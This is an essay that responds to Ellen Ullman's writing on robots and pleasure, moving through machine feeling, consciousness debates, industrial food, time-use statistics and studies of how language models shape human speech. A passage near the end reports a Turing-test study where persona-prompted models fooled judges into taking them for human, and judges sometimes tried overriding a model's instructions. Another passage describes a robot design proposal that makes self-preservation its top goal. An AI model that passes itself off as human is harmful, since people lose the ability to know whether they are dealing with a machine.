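Ullman has tended to underestimate what machines can learn from records of human behaviour. In the online discussion *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code*, Ullman (2017) wrote that drivers not only follow rules but also "read" other cars and can sense when one is about to cut them off. She thought the code for driverless cars would throw this experience away. Developers have since used recordings of traffic to train such cars to predict what other drivers will do, and driverless taxis now carry passengers around San Francisco, where "Dining with Robots" is set.

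People can know a lot about a sense they lack, as studies of people blind from birth show. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared twenty people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of twenty and thirty-five. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed on everything except colour, even though colour is the easiest of these for sighted people to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was, more than from remembered descriptions. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to call a banana yellow but reasoned about colour in much the same way.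 Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons.

A robot could be in much the same position with wine. It might choose the bottle well, predict who would like it and explain why the glass is wide. If understanding the pleasure of wine requires having felt it, the robot doesn't understand it, but neither does a lifelong teetotaller. The teetotaller has enjoyed other things, though, as a blind person has enjoyed music, and can guess at the pleasure of wine by comparison, which a machine that had never enjoyed anything could not do.

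### Turning Bentham round

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?" Ullman takes this as the question people usually ask to decide whether a creature is sentient in the strict sense, and proposes asking instead whether it can feel pleasure. Bentham, however, took it for granted that a horse could suffer, and argued that its suffering, rather than its powers of reason or speech, entitled it to protection. His question identifies the trait that matters morally but, like Ullman's, provides no way to detect it.

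People need food to survive, but they choose one food over another because of what Ullman calls "the deliciousness factor". Evolution steers them to the apple and away from the poison berry by making the apple sweet, crisp and a little tart. People therefore meet a sensible need by following a desire that is not very sensible. Ullman would look for a similar desire in a robot, and she wonders whether anyone will ever look into a robot's face and see that "some deep, inherent need" has driven it to seek a particular delight.

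This explains why people like apples, but the connection between need and pleasure is looser than she suggests. People enjoy Bordeaux, for example, though nobody needs it and alcohol is a mild poison. Even in animals, seeking a thing is separable from enjoying it. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. Such rats will starve with food in front of them, yet they responded to sugar in the mouth with the same facial movements as normal rats. They apparently still liked food but no longer wanted it. A robot's repeated return to its charger is therefore at most evidence that it wants to charge, not that it enjoys charging.

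Breazeal's views led Ullman to try to imagine a robot's inner life. She pictures the "delicious swallowing of electric current" by a connoisseur of voltages, who can taste the components the current has passed through as a drinker tastes soil and water in a wine. She thinks robots will delight in finding patterns and in running fast and without error. These are the virtues people want in machines, and she meets them again in the supermarket. The passage is partly a joke, but in it Ullman half concedes Breazeal's point. A steady current is to a machine roughly what food is to an animal, so by Ullman's own account of pleasure, a machine could reasonably enjoy it.

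Ullman conceded about as much in a 2017 interview with Morgan Meis for Literary Hub. She said she had tried to get close to the robot, even befriend it, by finding out what pleased it, but could not because its pleasures, standardization and consistency, were "inimical to our own". That is a reason not to invite the robot to dinner, but it assumes that the robot has pleasures. She also told Meis that there is "no hard break" between logic and feeling, because evolution made people toolmakers, knowers, social creatures and creatures that feel, all inseparably mixed. As evidence of a yearning for beauty, she mentioned the patterns that early people painted on clay pots, for which she saw no pressing survival need. The pots are a good example of pleasure, but they suggest that it is not closely tied to bodily need. And even if logic and feeling are inseparable in people, a different kind of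 mind might have one without the other.

### What wanting requires

Mike Loukides wrote about machine desire for the technology publisher O'Reilly after reading *Life in Code*. He could imagine a single program that played Go, played the piano and walked to the mailbox, and even a Go program that greeted him by name through a speaker and offered him a game. But he could not imagine a program wanting the game, or practising the piano for the sake of practice. He attributes this to the material the machine is made of, but adds that he can't imagine putting desire into DNA either, and every animal that wants anything has DNA. The real obstacle seems to be that people made the machine and he has seen inside it. Leibniz described a similar puzzle in 1714, when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A surgeon who opens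 a skull doesn't see desire either, so the puzzle is as much a problem for brains as for machines. Loukides ends by asking whether this is only a failure of his imagination.

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that bodies matter to consciousness. He proposes that the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, to keep the body within the limits of survival, and that emotions are how this regulation feels to the creature doing it. The regulation extends down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves from the materials and energy they take in. Unlike a program, which can move from one computer to another unchanged, a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from its living tissue. Seth therefore doubts that a simulation of the process would feel anything, just as a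 simulated storm gets nothing wet. His account supplies the mechanism that Ullman's argument lacks by connecting feeling to metabolism, which depends on food. Seth does not claim to have proved it, but he thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

Functionalists disagree. They hold that a state is a pleasure or a pain because of what causes it, what it leads to and how it affects other mental states. The right organisation would then be enough for pleasure, whatever the material. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defends that conclusion, though not the whole of functionalism, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. If the material mattered, her pleasure in a Bordeaux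 might have almost faded halfway through, while she still sincerely insisted that the wine was delicious. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

Seth answers that we can't simply assume a chip could do "exactly the same job" as a neuron. Some neurons appear to fire partly to deal with waste from their own metabolism, and a chip that did the same would need a metabolism too. That makes the replacement much harder than it sounds, but it doesn't show which of a neuron's jobs matter for pleasure. A functionalist can reply that clearing waste isn't part of tasting.

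Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) take a position between these in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*. Kismet's numerical tags came from Damasio's earlier idea that the brain marks options with bodily feelings. But Kismet's designer chose the numbers, and nothing happened to the robot if they were wrong. Man and Damasio want robots with soft, easily damaged bodies, sensors that register the damage, and self-preservation as the goal behind all their other goals. They argue that such a machine might come to care about what it does and have an equivalent of feelings.

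With Hartmut Neven, they tried a small version in software, described in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They built a neural network to classify pictures of digits and clothing, and made its learning rate depend on what it recognised, so that its perceptions could help or harm it. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, the network adapted better than ordinary ones. This suggests that vulnerability can be useful to a machine, but it is no evidence that the network felt anything.

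In 2002 Ullman asked whether a creature without "a body at risk" can feel fear. Man and Damasio think along similar lines, and a robot like theirs would help answer her question. But Ullman also insists that the body be inherited, which neither they nor Seth require. Seth's reasons concern what a living body is doing now, so they could apply to an organism assembled from scratch in a laboratory, even though it would have no ancestors.

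## The supermarket and people who live like machines

Ullman's dinner party, which she calls perfect, leaves stains on the tablecloth, crab shells that are beginning to stink and a kitchen full of dirty dishes. Two days later, at Safeway, everything is neat. Boxed dinners line the shelves, the meat comes in standard cuts under plastic, and the bunches of spinach and broccoli look cloned. As she picks out six unbruised limes, she realises that she is scared of the limes, of the five kinds of apple that seem to have vanished from the shelves, and of the dinner she will make and eat in thirty minutes that night. She isn't really worried about robots becoming indistinguishable from people, which now seems to her "a comic-book peril". She ends the essay fearing that "we are becoming them", after spending most of it asking what a robot would need to become like a person.

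Ullman prepared for this comparison when she imagined the robot's pleasures and gave it a delight in being fast, efficient and standardized. She now uses the same words for supermarket food, and then for the people who buy it, who need their shopping trips to be brief and organized and their time in the kitchen "efficiently spent". She argues mostly through this repetition, which lets a reader who laughed at a robot savouring its voltages recognize the same tastes in an ordinary weeknight.

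### Whose pleasures?

But people make and stock the food at Safeway for other people, not for robots. Limes look alike because wholesalers buy them by size and grade and shoppers leave the bruised ones behind. Industrial food is also older than robots. Canned food dates from the early nineteenth century, and frozen TV dinners were selling widely in the 1950s, before General Motors began using the first industrial robot at one of its plants in 1961.

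Ullman also chose the robot's pleasures herself, based on what people want in machines. When she finds the same pleasures in the supermarket, she is finding human wishes in a place that humans built. This comes close to the circular reasoning she criticised in Herbert Simon.

One detail at the checkout fits Ullman's phrase "the robots' pleasures" more literally. Scanners beep as the food, "labeled and bar-coded", passes along the belt. The barcode is there only for the scanner, so people have rearranged their food to suit a machine. The phrase could refer to requirements like this one. It could also mean, more loosely, that people have begun to judge their lives by standards that suit a machine, so that a dinner counts as good because it took thirty minutes. I think this looser meaning is the one Ullman cares about, and it doesn't depend on robots.

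Ullman objects to hurry that leaves no time for a dinner party, but a quick recipe can also make one possible. Child and her co-authors recommended the beef for entertaining guests "in a hurry" and pointed out that the cook could prepare the sauce ingredients in advance.

### Her mother's work

Ullman criticizes supermarkets but buys her own filet at the Ferry Building, and she admits that not everyone can afford to shop there and that few people have time to cook whatever looks fresh. Some of her friends would love to spend a rainy afternoon cooking the beef, but they work long hours and still get emails and calls at home, so they grab a jar of sauce instead. She blames the pressure they are under rather than their taste, and says that she is hurried too.

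The charge of nostalgia is harder to answer. The dinners Ullman misses took a lot of work, which in her mother's day fell to the hostess. Convenience food relieved women of much of it. Ullman seems to accept this in the coffeepot passage, but in the supermarket passage she treats the time saved only as a loss. A woman who comes home from a job and heats a boxed dinner may be living less like a machine than one who had to put three meals a day on the table at fixed hours.

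Ullman could reply that the time saved is no gain if people spend it working. Official figures give her some support, though not on cooking. In 2025 Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of about 43 minutes a day preparing food and cleaning up, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*. Women averaged 55 minutes and men 31. American women spent far longer on these tasks in the 1960s, but the decline has not continued since Ullman wrote. The same survey recorded an average of only about half an hour for the whole population in 2003 and 2004.

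The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that 66 per cent of people did some food preparation or cleanup on an average weekday and 63 per cent on a weekend day. If work were keeping people from cooking, we would expect the weekend figure to be higher. But making toast counts as much as making a cream sauce, so we can't tell much from these figures about what people cook.

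The survey supports Ullman more on socialising. On an average day in 2025, 30 per cent of people spent time socialising, down from 38 per cent in 2015, and the average time fell from 41 minutes to 35. This fits her remark about the "increasing rarity" of feasts, but only loosely, because the survey counts time at the table as eating and drinking even when there are guests. The 2025 results come from about 6,100 people, who each described a single day, and a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the autumn.

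Her impression of the food is partly right. A little over half the calories Americans eat come from ultra-processed food, industrial products made largely with ingredients that home cooks don't keep. That category includes most boxed dinners but not limes, spinach or plain cuts of meat, however uniform they look, so it covers only some of what alarmed her.

The example of apples is more doubtful. People often claim that most of the varieties Americans grew in the nineteenth century have died out, but the counts are disputed, partly because old catalogues listed the same apple under several names, and enthusiasts keep finding trees of varieties thought lost. Supermarkets did favour a few apples that store and travel well, above all the Red Delicious. But Gala overtook it as the most widely grown American apple in 2018, and shoppers have paid extra for the crisp, juicy Honeycrisp, so with apples,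 at least, people have not given up their own tastes for anyone else's.

In *Robot Kitchens, AI Cooks, and the Meaning of Food*, the philosopher Story (2025) has a similar worry about machines that cook. The head of one successful company told him that almost nobody will be cooking in thirty years. Story grants that robot kitchens could save time, effort and money and prevent hygiene and allergy mistakes, but he fears that people will lose touch with how their food is made, and so lose some of what makes meals meaningful. The technologists he has met promise every diner a meal fitted to personal tastes, which would do away with the identical dinners that frightened Ullman but would not bring back the feast.

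Story's own examples also suggest that a meaningful meal can be made from packaged food. Along with pufferfish in Tokyo, he remembers a "terrible" tuna casserole, full of shredded cheese and Goldfish crackers, that he made to give three friends a taste of his childhood.

### Passing for human

The fear Ullman dismissed has become more realistic since 2004. One of her examples was Stephen Byerley, a politician in Isaac Asimov's 1946 story "Evidence". An opponent says Byerley must be a robot because nobody has ever seen him eat. Byerley bites into an apple in front of the robot expert Susan Calvin, who says this proves nothing. Most real robots still couldn't pass as human at Ullman's dinner table, but many conversations between strangers now happen in text, where nobody expects to see anyone eat.

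In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and reported the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025). Participants took turns as the judge and as the person being judged. Each judge had five minutes to message a person and a model at the same time, on a split screen. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

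With those instructions, judges chose the language model GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73 per cent of its games. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent. Undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time, even though they could quiz each other about campus life. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, which suggests that most judges were paying attention. In a later fifteen-minute experiment with 205 new participants, GPT-5 won 59 per cent.

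Ullman's way of testing a robot would probably have worked badly for these judges. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of people describing such experiences. A model could easily answer a question about the pleasure of a good Bordeaux. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, though few did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

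The test is a limited measure of how easily machines could pass as human in ordinary life. The judges were not experts, the conversations were short, and without the detailed persona GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games, even though it was told that its goal was to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and not raw brainpower. Passing it is no evidence that a model feels anything. But a machine can deceive people without feeling anything, so Ullman was wrong to call this danger obsolete. Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is a person.

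The reasons judges gave also bear on Ullman's remaining fear. They often took a typo or a gap in knowledge as a sign that a witness was human, and verdicts based on such gaps were among the most accurate. The judges apparently still associated correctness with machines and did not expect it of other people.

### Growing more alike

Ullman's worry had widened beyond food by the time *Life in Code* came out. "Computing is now involved in every aspect of your life," she told Kirkus Reviews in 2017. She called the modern car a robot and said she had bought the oldest and least complicated one she could find. She also saw pleasures in technology, and thought the question was "how we find our individual voices". Researchers have since taken up a similar question by measuring whether language models make people's writing and speech more alike.

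In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) first looked at about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text's complexity and tracked month by month how widely the scores varied. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variation trended downward in all three groups. However, it had already been falling among the abstracts, and the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline among the news articles.

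They also had three models polish stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The polished versions kept nearly all of the meaning, but their complexity varied 21 to 50 per cent less, depending on the texts and the model. Programs that predict a writer's personal characteristics were also six percentage points less accurate on average on the polished versions, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

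This is fairly good evidence that prose is becoming more standardized, at least in its complexity, but weaker evidence that people are. Having a model tidy up an essay is a little like buying a jar of sauce, in that it makes the product more uniform without necessarily changing the person. To find out whether people are changing, it helps to listen to them speak without a model's help.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did this with podcasts, and by 2026 they had enlarged the study to 737,083 hours of unscripted talk. They identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", and estimated how common each would have been without ChatGPT, based on a combination of other words whose use had previously followed the same trend. In science and technology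 podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above that estimate in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

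The participants were native English speakers tested in a single session, so the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts. People also pick up words from each other to about the same degree, and nobody would say that this makes them less human. Yakura and colleagues point out that it is new for so many people to be talking to the same few chatbots. A chatbot can pass a word to millions of people at once, whereas one borrowed from a friend usually stays within a circle of friends.

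But once "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing, podcasters began to drop it, and its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. OpenAI's newer models also use it less, which may account for some of the fall. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, have stayed above their estimates. Hardly anyone in the experiment noticed that they were sounding like a machine, but people seem able to resist it when they do notice.
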